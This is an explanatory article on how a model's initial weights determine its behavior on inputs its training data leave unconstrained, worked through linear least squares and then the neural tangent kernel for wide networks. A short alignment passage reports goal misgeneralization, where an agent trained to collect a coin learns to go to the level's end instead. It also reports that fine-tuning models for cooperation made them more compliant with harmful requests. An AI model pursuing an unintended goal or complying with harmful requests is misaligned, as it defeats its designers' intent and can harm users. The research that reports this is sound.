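# How initialization decides a model's behavior in directions its training data do not span

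## The question and the terms it needs

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, until its outputs match a set of examples. Modern models usually have far more parameters than the examples can determine. Many settings of the parameters then match the examples exactly but can give different outputs for almost any other input. Which of these settings training reaches depends partly on the parameters' initial values. Mathematicians know exactly how this dependence works for simple linear models, but for neural networks they know it only in special cases that leave out much of what makes networks useful.

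### Two weights, one example

The smallest instructive case has two parameters, or weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The model takes a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$ as input and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its only training example has input $(1, 1)$ and target output 2. All weights that add up to 2 fit this example equally well, and they form a straight line when $w_2$ is plotted against $w_1$. Here are four points on that line, with the output each one gives on four inputs.

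| Weights | Norm | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (3, 3) | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| (5, −3) | 5.83 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

All four agree at $(3, 3)$, because that input is three times the training input and a linear model has to triple its output too. They disagree at $(1, -1)$, where moving further along the line can produce any output. The input $(1, 0)$ is half of $(1, 1)$ plus half of $(1, -1)$, so the training example fixes a contribution of 1 from the $(1, 1)$ part and leaves the contribution from the $(1, -1)$ part undetermined.

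*Extrapolation* is prediction on inputs unlike the training inputs. In the table, the training data determine the prediction at $(3, 3)$ but not at $(1, 0)$, even though $(3, 3)$ is further from the training input. In a linear model, whether the data determine a prediction depends on the input's direction rather than its distance from the training input. The input $(1, -1)$ is orthogonal (at right angles) to the only training input, so it is an *off-data direction*.

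The *training loss* measures how badly the model misses its targets. With squared error it is $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$ here, which is zero on the line and positive everywhere else. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step against the gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. If the weights start at $(3, 1)$, the output on the training input is 4, which is 2 too high, and the gradient is $(4, 4)$. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to $(2.6, 0.6)$ and the output drops to 3.2. Further steps bring the weights arbitrarily close to $(2, 0)$, the second row of the table.

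Every point on the line is an *interpolating solution*, a parameter setting that fits every training example exactly. The model has a line of them because it is *overparameterized*, meaning it has more adjustable parameters than independent constraints from its data. A second example with input $(2, 2)$ and target 4 would not add an independent constraint, since every point on the line already fits it, but one with input $(1, 0)$ and target 2 would leave $(2, 0)$ as the only solution.

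The *row space* consists of all weight directions that are combinations of the training inputs, here the multiples of $(1, 1)$. It is named for the matrix whose rows are the training inputs. The *null space* consists of the directions orthogonal to every training input, here the multiples of $(1, -1)$. Moving the weights along the null space changes no training prediction, so the line of solutions runs parallel to it. The *norm* of a weight vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. On the line of solutions, the norm is smallest at $(1, 1)$, where the line crosses the row space. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) describes the same geometry and adds that gradient descent can reach every interpolating solution by starting from different weights.

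Those starting weights are the model's *initialization*, and the function the model computes with them is its *initial function*, $f_0$. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) shows that in linear regression, gradient descent ends at the interpolating solution nearest to its start. From $(0, 0)$ it ends at $(1, 1)$, and from $(3, 1)$ it ends at $(2, 0)$. The change in the second case, $(-1, -1)$, is the *minimum-norm correction*, the smallest change that makes the model fit the training data. The part of the starting weights that lies in the null space is a *frozen component*. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes it as the part not "seen" by the data, which gradient descent leaves unchanged. The model that started at $(3, 1)$ therefore outputs 2 on the input $(1, -1)$ both before and after training.

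### What picks one solution out of many

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning method settle on one solution among those that fit the training data. Belkin (2021) points out in *Fit without fear* that the data cannot explain why some interpolating solutions predict new cases well and others badly, since all of them fit the data equally well. His example uses curves built from random piecewise-linear units. A curve with 30 parameters, slightly more than the data require, passes through the training points but overfits badly between them, while one with 3,000 fits just as exactly and looks smooth.

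The guess that training picks the simplest function that fits the data explains little until "simple" is defined for neural networks. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a forum post on neural tangent kernel theory and its relevance to alignment, rules out program length as the definition. The parity function, which reports whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, can be computed by a very short program but is hard for neural networks to learn.

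The way a model is written down also matters. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) fitted curves with Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial per degree, and varied how strongly the scaling of the polynomials favored low degrees. With fewer polynomials than samples, the scaling made no difference because the data determined the fit. With more polynomials than samples, it changed the error on new points. Which correction is smallest depends on how the model is scaled, so any claim about what initialization decides also depends on that choice of scaling.

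### Kernels, networks and the two regimes

A *kernel* is a function of two inputs that measures how strongly the model links them. In the two-weight model the kernel is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The kernel value of the training input $(1, 1)$ with itself is 2. Its value with $(3, 3)$ is 6, with $(1, 0)$ is 1, and with $(1, -1)$ is 0. Training on $(1, 1)$ changes the output at each input in proportion to these values. Training from the initial weights $(3, 1)$ lowered the output by 2 at $(1, 1)$, by 6 at $(3, 3)$, and by 1 at $(1, 0)$, and left it unchanged at $(1, -1)$. The Gaussian kernel falls off with distance, so each training example mostly affects the outputs at nearby inputs. A *kernel machine* predicts with a weighted sum of the kernel values between a new input and each training input, using one coefficient per training input.

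A neural network passes its input through layers of weights and simple nonlinear functions. The intermediate numbers are its hidden activations, and the input properties they represent are its features. The initialization usually sets each weight at random. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count the initialization as part of the learning rule, along with the update equation and settings such as the step size. When a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model, though, the initialization is that model, and $f_0$ is the function it computes before fine-tuning.

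A network's output is nonlinear in its weights, so the raw inputs no longer show which weight directions the data constrain. The *tangent features* of each input are used instead. These are the derivatives of the output at that input with respect to every parameter, and they measure how much the output would change if one nudged each weight. The inner product of two inputs' tangent features is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK). It measures how much fitting one input changes the output at the other, just as the plain inner product of the inputs does in a linear model with two weights.

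Tangent features depend on the weights, which change during training. In the *lazy regime*, the tangent features stay almost constant, so the network behaves like a linear model in its parameters. With squared error, the trained function is then the initial function plus a correction that the kernel determines. In the *feature-learning regime*, or rich regime, the tangent features change substantially.

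The difference is visible in a network with one input and two weights in sequence, whose output is $a \cdot w \cdot x$. Its tangent features at $x = 1$ are $w$ and $a$. If both weights start at 1 and training raises the output from 1 to 4, both weights reach 2 and the tangent features double. If both weights start at 10 and training raises the output from 100 to 103, the weights reach only about 10.15 and the tangent features change by 1.5 percent. The output rises by 3 in both cases, so the starting scale alone moves the network from one regime towards the other.

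Simon and colleagues show this contrast in a larger case, reproducing an experiment that Chizat and colleagues published in 2019. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to match a target network with three, multiplying the trained network's output by either 0.1 or 30. With 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the target network's three units. With 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Simon and colleagues compare the second outcome to elastic deformation, in which a small force stretches a material without changing its atomic structure, and the first to plastic deformation, in which a larger force rearranges that structure. People disagree about exactly what counts as feature learning, but Simon and colleagues set a minimum that all sides accept: the hidden activations on a given input must change from their initial values.

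Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, derives a single "richness" scale for very wide networks, with lazy training at one end and full feature learning at the other. Real networks have finite width, so their behavior changes smoothly along the scale. A sharp break appears only in the limit of infinite width. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that even one scale is too coarse to describe the different ways networks learn features. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that, for some tasks, intermediate regimes generalize better than either extreme.

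The evidence is mixed on which regime describes networks in actual use. Lavie and colleagues write that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. Simon and colleagues agree that linearized networks miss feature learning and often overstate how much data a network needs, but they also cite recent evidence that fine-tuning of language models happens in a nearly linear regime. These claims are compatible because pretraining from random weights and fine-tuning a pretrained model are different stages of training. If the fine-tuning evidence holds up, "initial function plus a small correction" describes a fine-tuned model almost literally, but this has to be checked for each model.

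### The question, and how to go about it

Once the training loss is zero, what determines the model's output on inputs the data do not constrain? How much of the exact answer for linear models also holds for networks that learn features?

The regime can change the answer. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports on networks that learned exclusive-or (output "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds) from continuously varying inputs, with one region held out of training. Rich networks, which started from small weights, generalized to the held-out region, but lazy networks did not. The lazy networks' hidden representations were random projections set by their initialization, whereas the rich networks had learned to ignore irrelevant inputs. This is one small task, but it shows that a formula that works for lazy networks can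 fail for rich ones in regions without training data.

The formula "initial function plus smallest correction" is also awkward for networks that learn features. Karkada shows that wide networks need small initial outputs to learn features, and in the infinite-width version of the rich regime that Simon and colleagues describe, the initial function is zero everywhere, so the formula's first term is zero. Initialization still matters in such networks, since its scale can change which class of solutions training reaches, but the starting weights must have this effect through something other than the values of $f_0$.

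These questions matter to people who study AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because good behavior on training data does not by itself determine behavior elsewhere. In an example from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an agent receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin, but it learns to go to the end of the level. The two goals coincide closely in training and lead to different behavior later, much as two points on the line of weights agree at $(1, 1)$ and disagree at $(1, -1)$. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give that name to cases where a system competently pursues an undesired goal although its designers specified the right one. Since networks with equal training performance can compute their outputs in different ways, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What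 You Eat*, conclude that standard testing cannot give sufficient assurance of safety. Behavior outside the training data is also still hard to predict. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned three language models on 50 demonstrations of one trait at a time and measured the side effects on other traits. Training for cooperation made all three more compliant with harmful requests. The best predictor of the side effects was the same fine-tuning run on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71, while the best forecasts from Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger language model, reached about 0.35. They ran each combination only once, and their results do not isolate initialization as the cause. The results do show that intuition predicts untrained behavior poorly, which is a reason to want a calculation.

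We start with linear least squares, where we can compute the final weights directly and see which part of the initialization survives training. The same calculation extends to kernels and, through them, to very wide networks, where it predicts whole functions. If a trained model keeps its initial function where the data do not constrain it, we can ask which initial function to choose and what a good choice achieves. The formula applies to an actual network if the tangent features stayed fixed during training, so we need to check this before relying on the formula. If they changed, we look for what training still leaves fixed, which may be part of the first-layer weights or a quantity that appears only after transforming the weights. The last step is to measure how much of trained networks' behavior off the data still depends on the initialization.

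## What gradient descent leaves unchanged in linear least squares

The two-weight model's output at $(1, -1)$ stayed at its initial value because every gradient step moved the weights along the training input, which is orthogonal to $(1, -1)$. With any number of weights and examples, the output likewise stays fixed at every input orthogonal to all the training inputs, and the proof is short.

### The derivation

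A linear model with weights $w$ outputs $w \cdot x$ on the input $x$. Given training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and targets $y_1, \dots, y_n$, least squares minimizes

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

The factor of one half cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating the square, so the gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i .$$

The gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's current error on it. It therefore always lies in the row space, so no step can change the weights' component in the null space. If $P$ is the projection onto the null space and $w_k$ are the weights after $k$ steps, then $Pw_k = Pw_0$ for every $k$.

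The row-space part does move. Suppose that some weights fit all the examples, and let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs. Exactly one interpolating solution lies in the row space, because the difference between two of them would lie in both the row space and the null space, and only the zero vector does. This solution is the one with the smallest norm, $w^* = X^{+}y$, where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$. The loss is strictly convex within the row space, so small enough steps take the row-space part of the weights to $w^*$. *Neural Network Approximation* puts the two parts together:

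$$w_\infty = w^* + P w_0 .$$

As in the two-weight model, this limit is the interpolating solution closest to $w_0$. Every other interpolating solution has the form $w_\infty + v$, where $v$ is a nonzero vector in the null space. The total change $w_\infty - w_0$ lies in the row space, so it is orthogonal to $v$. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from $w_0$ to $w_\infty + v$ is $\|w_\infty - w_0\|^2 + \|v\|^2$, which is greater than the squared distance to $w_\infty$.

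To get the trained model's prediction, split the input into a row-space part and a null-space part, $x = x_R + x_N$. Parts from different spaces are orthogonal, so the mixed products vanish:

$$f_\infty(x) = w^* \cdot x_R + w_0 \cdot x_N .$$

The trained model's prediction is the minimum-norm solution applied to the part of the input in the span of the training data, plus the initial weights applied to the part orthogonal to that span. Equivalently, $f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + X^{+}(y - Xw_0) \cdot x$, where the second term is a correction computed from the initial model's errors on the training set.

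The model must be linear in its weights, but it can be nonlinear in the raw input. *Neural Network Approximation* derives the result for weighted sums of fixed functions, such as the powers of a scalar input in a polynomial. The vector of those functions' values at a data point then replaces $x$.

### A worked example

Suppose the training inputs are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, with targets 2 and 4, and training starts from $w_0 = (0, 3, -1)$. The null space consists of the multiples of $(0, 1, -1)$. Projecting $w_0$ onto it gives $(0, 2, -2)$, the component that training leaves unchanged. The minimum-norm solution is $(2, 2, 2)$. Training ends at the sum of these two vectors, $(2, 4, 0)$.

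The initial outputs on the two examples are 0 and 2, so both errors are $-2$ and the gradient is $(-2, -2, -2)$. The first step, with step size 0.1, moves the weights to $(0.2, 3.2, -0.8)$. All three weights have changed, but the difference between the second and third is still 4, and it stays 4 throughout training. Because the frozen component is a combination of weights, someone who compares only individual weights before and after training can miss it.

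| Input | Output before training | After training from (0, 3, −1) | After training from (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), trained | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 1), trained | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 1, −1) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The input $(0, 1, 0)$ is halfway between $(0, 1, 1)$ and $(0, 1, -1)$, so the data and the initial weights each contribute 2 to the model's final output there. Training changes that output from 3 to 4, so a change in output doesn't show that the data fully determined it. If the initial weights are ten times larger, $(0, 30, -10)$, the trained model still fits both examples exactly but outputs 22 at $(0, 1, 0)$.

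### Mini-batches, momentum and early stopping

A mini-batch gradient, computed from a few examples at a time, is still a combination of training inputs, so it leaves the null-space part of the weights unchanged. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, and sums of row-space vectors remain in the row space. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) uses this argument to show that stochastic gradient descent, momentum, Nesterov's method and conjugate gradients almost all reach the same minimum-norm solution from a zero start. From any other start, the same argument applies to the change in the weights. The exception is momentum carried over from earlier training on other data. It can have a null-space component, which shifts the null-space part of the weights before dying out.

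Clipping or normalizing a gradient multiplies the whole vector by a single number, which changes its length but not its direction. Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026) proved in *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* that mini-batch training with either modification still converges to the interpolating solution nearest the initialization if the steps are small enough.

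Early stopping also leaves the null-space component exactly at its initial value, since no step changes it. The row-space component, however, has not yet converged. Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of $X^\top X$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. In the worked example, the eigenvalues are 1 and 2. After ten steps of size 0.1, the outputs on the two training inputs are about 1.30 and 3.79, still short of their targets of 2 and 4.

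In real data, some eigenvalues are tiny but not zero. With an eigenvalue of 0.001 and a step size of 0.1, about 37 percent of the initial error in that direction remains after 10,000 steps. The error eventually decays, but a short training run barely reduces it, so a model stopped early can keep much more of its initialization than the null-space component alone.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whether or not the data constrain it. With a decay coefficient $\delta$, the update becomes

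$$w_{k+1} = (1 - \eta\delta)\, w_k - \eta \nabla L(w_k).$$

The gradient still has no null-space part, so the null-space component after $k$ steps is $(1 - \eta\delta)^k P w_0$, which decays to zero. The row-space part converges to a point that doesn't depend on $w_0$ and falls slightly short of an exact fit.

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the factor is 0.999. The worked example then fits its data to within a few percent in a few dozen steps, but the output at $(0, 1, -1)$ takes 693 steps to fall from 4 to 2 and about 6,000 to fall below 0.01. How much of the initialization remains depends on the product of step size, decay coefficient and number of steps, not just on whether a developer used weight decay. A run of 10,000 steps with $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.1$ would leave 90 percent of the frozen component in place. Decay towards the initial weights, rather than towards zero,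 would preserve the whole component.

In *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026) treat this slow shrinking as a separate phase of training and speed it up with momentum. They set the momentum coefficient to $1 - 2\sqrt{\eta\delta}$, the value at which the frozen weights decay fastest without oscillating. The number of steps then scales as $1/\sqrt{\eta\delta}$ instead of $1/(\eta\delta)$, roughly 30 instead of 1,000 for the numbers above. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes another algorithm that removes the frozen weights. In experiments on linear networks with too few examples, networks trained this way eventually matched the test error of a network with its frozen weights pruned.

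### Adam and the choice of coordinates

The widely used optimizer Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. The divisors differ between weights, so the resulting step generally isn't a combination of training inputs.

The worked example is an exception because its second and third weights always have equal gradients, so Adam moves them equally and their difference stays at 4. If the second input is instead $(0, 1, 2)$, with the same target and start, the null space consists of the multiples of $(0, 2, -1)$, and the initial output at $(0, 2, -1)$ is 7. Plain gradient descent moves the third weight twice as far as the second, ends at $(2, 3.6, 0.2)$ and leaves that output at 7. Adam's division cancels the factor of two, so Adam moves both weights equally, ends at $(2, 4, 0)$ and raises that output to 8. Both solutions fit the data exactly.

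This calculation omits the small constant that Adam adds to each divisor to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant included, the step size can also affect which solution training reaches. Ghane and colleagues studied a simplified Adam without momentum. Early in training, while gradients are large, it moves all weights by nearly equal amounts, and late in training it behaves like plain gradient descent. The step size affects how far the weights travel before this change. On a problem with two weights and one example, they found that different step sizes led to different interpolating solutions, all with zero loss. They also proved that the distance between this optimizer's solution and that of gradient descent is at most a constant times the distance gradient descent travels from the start. In fine-tuning, where the start may already be close to a solution, the two solutions can therefore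 be close.

An optimizer that converges to a solution other than the one nearest its starting point may do better or worse on new data. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) restates a constructed classification problem in which Adam and similar methods, started from zero, label every unseen example positive. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) reports the reverse on another constructed problem, where gradient descent predicts only one class and the adaptive methods usually predict the correct class.

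Adam does keep a weight at its initial value if the corresponding input coordinate is zero in every training example. The gradient for that weight is then always zero, and dividing it by a positive number, as Adam does, still gives zero. For example, in a text classifier with one weight per word, the weight of a word that never occurs in the training texts doesn't change unless weight decay shrinks it.

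Plain gradient descent also depends on the coordinates, though less than Adam does. Rotating them doesn't change the result, because rotation preserves lengths and angles, but stretching them does. If we write the third weight in the original worked example as $w_3 = 10u_3$ and train $u_3$ instead, a small change in $u_3$ has ten times the effect on the output, so training makes most of the correction there. The weights end at about $(2, 3.02, 0.98)$, and the output at $(0, 1, -1)$ falls from 4 to 2.04. The quantity that stays fixed is now $100w_2 - w_3$, which equals 301 before and after training. The data and the initial function are the same, and only the unit of one weight has changed. Mirror descent generalizes gradient descent by replacing ordinary distance from the initial weights with other measures of distance.

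### Weight normalization

Some training methods change the parameterization in a way that no fixed stretching can reproduce. Weight normalization writes the weights as $w = gu$, a length $g$ times a unit vector $u$, and trains the two separately. When training turns $u$ towards the row space, its length has to remain 1, so its null-space part must shrink. Wu, Dobriban and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization and Convergence for Weight Normalization*, worked out by how much in the limit of very small steps. If $u_N$ is the null-space part of $u$, and $c$ is the ratio of the step size for $g$ to the step size for $u$, then at any time $t$

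$$u_N(t) = \exp\!\left(\frac{g_0^2 - g_t^2}{2c}\right) u_N(0).$$

The null-space part of the actual weights is $g u_N$, so over the whole of training it changes by a factor of

$$\frac{g_\infty}{g_0} \exp\!\left(\frac{g_0^2 - g_\infty^2}{2c}\right).$$

In the worked example with $c = 1$, the squared length grows from 10 to about 12.69. The factor is 0.29, so the output at $(0, 1, -1)$ falls from 4 to 1.17. From the tenfold start $(0, 30, -10)$, the squared length shrinks slightly and the factor is 1.11, so the output at $(0, 1, -1)$ rises from 40 to 44.4. This is further from the minimum-norm solution than plain gradient descent would leave it.

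Wu and colleagues conclude that weight normalization ends closer to the minimum-norm solution than gradient descent whenever the length $g$ grows. But their comparison assumes that the null-space part gradient descent leaves unchanged is $g_\infty u_N(0)$, when it is $g_0 u_N(0)$. With the correct value, growth in $g$ can outweigh the exponential decay if $c$ is large, and the null-space part under weight normalization can then grow even if it starts small. Keeping $c$ small avoids this. They also show that training $g$ only after $u$ has converged leads to the minimum-norm solution.

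### Logistic loss

Classifiers usually train on a different loss. With labels $\ell_i$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, the logistic loss is $\sum_i \log(1 + e^{-\ell_i w \cdot x_i})$, and its gradient is

$$-\sum_i \frac{\ell_i}{1 + e^{\ell_i w \cdot x_i}}\, x_i .$$

This is again a combination of training inputs, so gradient descent doesn't change the null-space part of the weights, as with squared error. But the row-space part grows without bound if the data are linearly separable, meaning that some vector $v$ has $\ell_i v \cdot x_i > 0$ for every example. Each gradient step then increases $v \cdot w$, and these increases can shrink toward zero only if the denominators grow without bound, which requires the weights to do so too. Since the null-space part can't change, all of the growth happens in the row space.

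In this version of the worked example, both inputs have the label $+1$ and training again starts from $(0, 3, -1)$. The steps are small, and training time is the step size times the number of steps. At time 1,000, the output on $(0, 1, 1)$ has risen from 2 to about 7.60, and it keeps rising roughly with the logarithm of time. The output on $(0, 1, -1)$ is still 4, which the model converts to a 98 percent probability of the positive class. Training from zero weights would keep that probability at 50 percent, however long it ran.

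Ghane and colleagues cite proofs that gradient descent on separable data converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. The frozen component shrinks towards zero as a share of the weights' total length, so the learned part eventually decides the class of any input on which the maximum-margin classifier gives a nonzero output. For the input $(0, 1, -3)$, the output starts at 6 and doesn't turn negative until about time 1,490. For inputs that lie entirely in the null space, the maximum-margin classifier outputs zero, and the initial weights decide the class however long training lasts.

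### What a random frozen component costs

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, calculated how much random initial weights add to the error on new inputs. In their setup, a "teacher" with $N$ random weights of variance $\sigma_w^2$ generates the targets for $P$ examples, with added noise of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. The inputs are Gaussian with an expected squared length of 1. A linear "student" starts from independent random weights of variance $\sigma_0^2$ and trains by gradient descent with small steps. Its average squared error on new examples at time $t$ is

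$$E(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_0^2)\, e^{-2\lambda_i t/\tau} + \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\lambda_i}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda_i t/\tau}\right)^2\right] + \sigma_\epsilon^2 ,$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of training and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues introduced above. The first term measures how far the student's weights still are from the teacher's, and the second measures how much noise the student has fitted. In a direction with $\lambda_i = 0$, the exponential stays at 1 forever and the noise term is zero. With fewer examples than weights, such directions make up a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the total, where $\alpha = P/N$. For large $N$ and long training, the error becomes

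$$(1 - \alpha)(\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_0^2) + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_\epsilon^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2 .$$

The initialization therefore adds $(1 - \alpha)\sigma_0^2$ to the error. With 1,000 weights, 250 noiseless examples and $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, a student that starts from zero ends with an error of 0.75. A student that starts with weights as large as the teacher's ends with 1.5, which is worse than the error of 1 from a model that always outputs zero. If the initial weights are three times as large as the teacher's, the error is 7.5. All three students fit the training data perfectly. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the second student's error would be 0.2. With at least as many independent examples as weights, the frozen component disappears.

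The formula adds the same error for each frozen direction because it assumes that inputs vary equally in every direction. Real inputs don't, and a frozen direction adds no error if new inputs never vary along it. In the journal version of the paper, Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) give the general form of the added error, which is $\sigma_0^2$ times the variance of new inputs within the null space. They tested it on networks with a random, untrained first layer, whose output is linear in the trained weights. With 50 training examples, larger initial weights increased the test error of a network with 200 hidden units but not that of a network with 10.

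Muscarnera and colleagues looked for a similar effect in ordinary neural networks by varying the initialization scale on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Test loss grew roughly with the cube of the final weight norm. This result matches the linear case only loosely, because changing the scale also changes how much a network learns features, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

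Random initial weights raise the average error because they are independent of the teacher's weights. Without noise, the trained student differs from the teacher only in the null space, by as much as its initial weights did there. If the targets in the worked example came from a teacher with weights $(2, 4, 0)$, training from $(0, 3, -1)$ would recover that teacher exactly, and training from zero would miss it by $(0, 2, -2)$.

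## The initial function plus a correction in kernel models and very wide networks

The least-squares formula requires a model that is linear in its weights. In the lazy regime, a neural network behaves almost like one, so we can replace it with its linear approximation around the initial weights and reuse the least-squares calculation.

### Deriving the formula

Let $\theta$ be the vector of all the network's parameters, $\theta_0$ its initial value, and $\phi(x)$ the tangent features of input $x$ at $\theta_0$. The linearized network is

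$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \phi(x) \cdot \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \theta - \theta_0 .$$

To fit the data, $\phi(x_i) \cdot \Delta$ has to equal the residual $y_i - f_0(x_i)$ for every training example. This is a least-squares problem with tangent features as inputs, residuals as targets and a starting point of zero, so gradient descent ends at its minimum-norm solution. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the training examples' tangent features. If these rows are linearly independent, the solution is

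$$\Delta = \Phi^\top K^{-1}(y - f_0(X)), \qquad K = \Phi\Phi^\top ,$$

and substituting it into the linearized network gives

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + k(x, X)\, K^{-1}\, (y - f_0(X)) .$$

Here $X$ is the list of $n$ training inputs, $y$ their targets and $f_0(X)$ the initial outputs on them. The function $k(x, x') = \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')$ is the neural tangent kernel at the initial weights. The row $k(x, X)$ contains the kernel values between $x$ and each training input, and the $n \times n$ matrix $K$ those between each pair of training inputs. Multiplying the residuals $y - f_0(X)$ by $K^{-1}$ gives one coefficient per training example. The inverse is necessary because fitting one example also changes the outputs on the others.

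Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, also solve for the outputs during training. When gradient descent takes very small steps, the formula at time $t$ has $K^{-1}(I - e^{-Kt})$ in place of $K^{-1}$, so one can compute the linearized network's output at any stage without running the training.

The correction is always a weighted sum of the $n$ functions $k(\cdot, x_i)$. A linearized network with a billion parameters and 100 training examples can therefore change its initial function in only 100 independent ways.

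### One training point

Suppose the kernel is $k(x, x') = e^{-(x - x')^2/2}$ and the only training example has input 0 and target 1. The initial function is 0.4 at 0, −0.3 at 1 and 0.8 at 3. The matrix $K$ is the number 1 and the residual is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, so the correction is $0.6\, e^{-x^2/2}$.

| Input | Initial output | Kernel value with 0 | Correction | Trained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
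| 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.607 | 0.364 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.807 |

The correction is large enough to change the output's sign at $x=1$, but it is almost zero at $x=3$, where the model's output is almost the same as before training. How far the correction reaches depends on the kernel. With a kernel three times as wide, $e^{-(x-x')^2/18}$, the trained outputs at $x=1$ and $x=3$ would be 0.27 and 1.16.

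We can regroup the formula to separate what the targets contribute from what the initial function contributes:

$$f_\infty(x) = k(x,X)K^{-1}y + \big[f_0(x) - k(x,X)K^{-1}f_0(X)\big].$$

The bracket is the part of the initial function that the same kernel cannot predict from that function's values on the training inputs. In the example, at input 1, the targets contribute 0.61 and the bracket contributes −0.54. At input 3, the targets contribute 0.01 and the bracket contributes 0.80. As in the linear case, a random initial function adds error on average through this bracket.

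### Closest in parameters and in kernel norm

The parameter change $\Delta$ is the shortest one that fits the data. The trained function is also the closest to $f_0$ among functions that fit, if we measure distance with the *kernel norm*. The kernel norm of a function $g$ is the length of the shortest parameter change $v$ with $\phi(x) \cdot v = g(x)$ for every $x$. Any correction that fits the data must come from a parameter change that fits the data, and none of these is shorter than $\Delta$, so no such correction has a smaller kernel norm than the trained one. The trained correction's squared norm is $r^\top K^{-1} r$, where $r$ is the vector of residuals. In the one-point example it is 0.36, so the parameters move a distance of 0.6.

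Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, prove both versions for any smooth loss whose gradient is zero only at an exact fit. Replacing squared error with fourth-power error, for example, changes the path of training but not where it ends. The result doesn't cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, because cross-entropy pushes the weights towards infinity, as the logistic loss does.

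For networks that are only approximately linear, *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* proves a weaker statement. If the tangent features change little near the start and the singular values of $\Phi$ stay between positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, gradient descent ends at a solution at most $4\beta/\alpha$ times as far from the start as the nearest one. When training examples are nearly redundant, $\alpha$ is tiny, so the guarantee allows solutions much farther from the start than the nearest one.

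### Very wide networks

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and showed why very wide networks follow the formula. As the width of each hidden layer in a fully connected network with random initial weights grows to infinity, the kernel converges to a fixed function that depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. In this limit, the kernel stays constant during training.

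Initialization therefore affects the trained function in two ways. The distribution of the initial weights determines the kernel, and the particular draw determines $f_0$. Two infinitely wide networks that differ only in their random seed have the same kernel, so after training they differ only in the bracketed part of the regrouped formula. Jacot and colleagues trained ten networks of width 50 and ten of width 1,000 on four points of a circle. The mean and spread of the outputs across seeds were close to the infinite-width prediction, even at width 50. Lee and colleagues prove that, if the step size is small enough, the gap between a real network and its linearization shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. A developer still has to test whether a particular network is wide enough.

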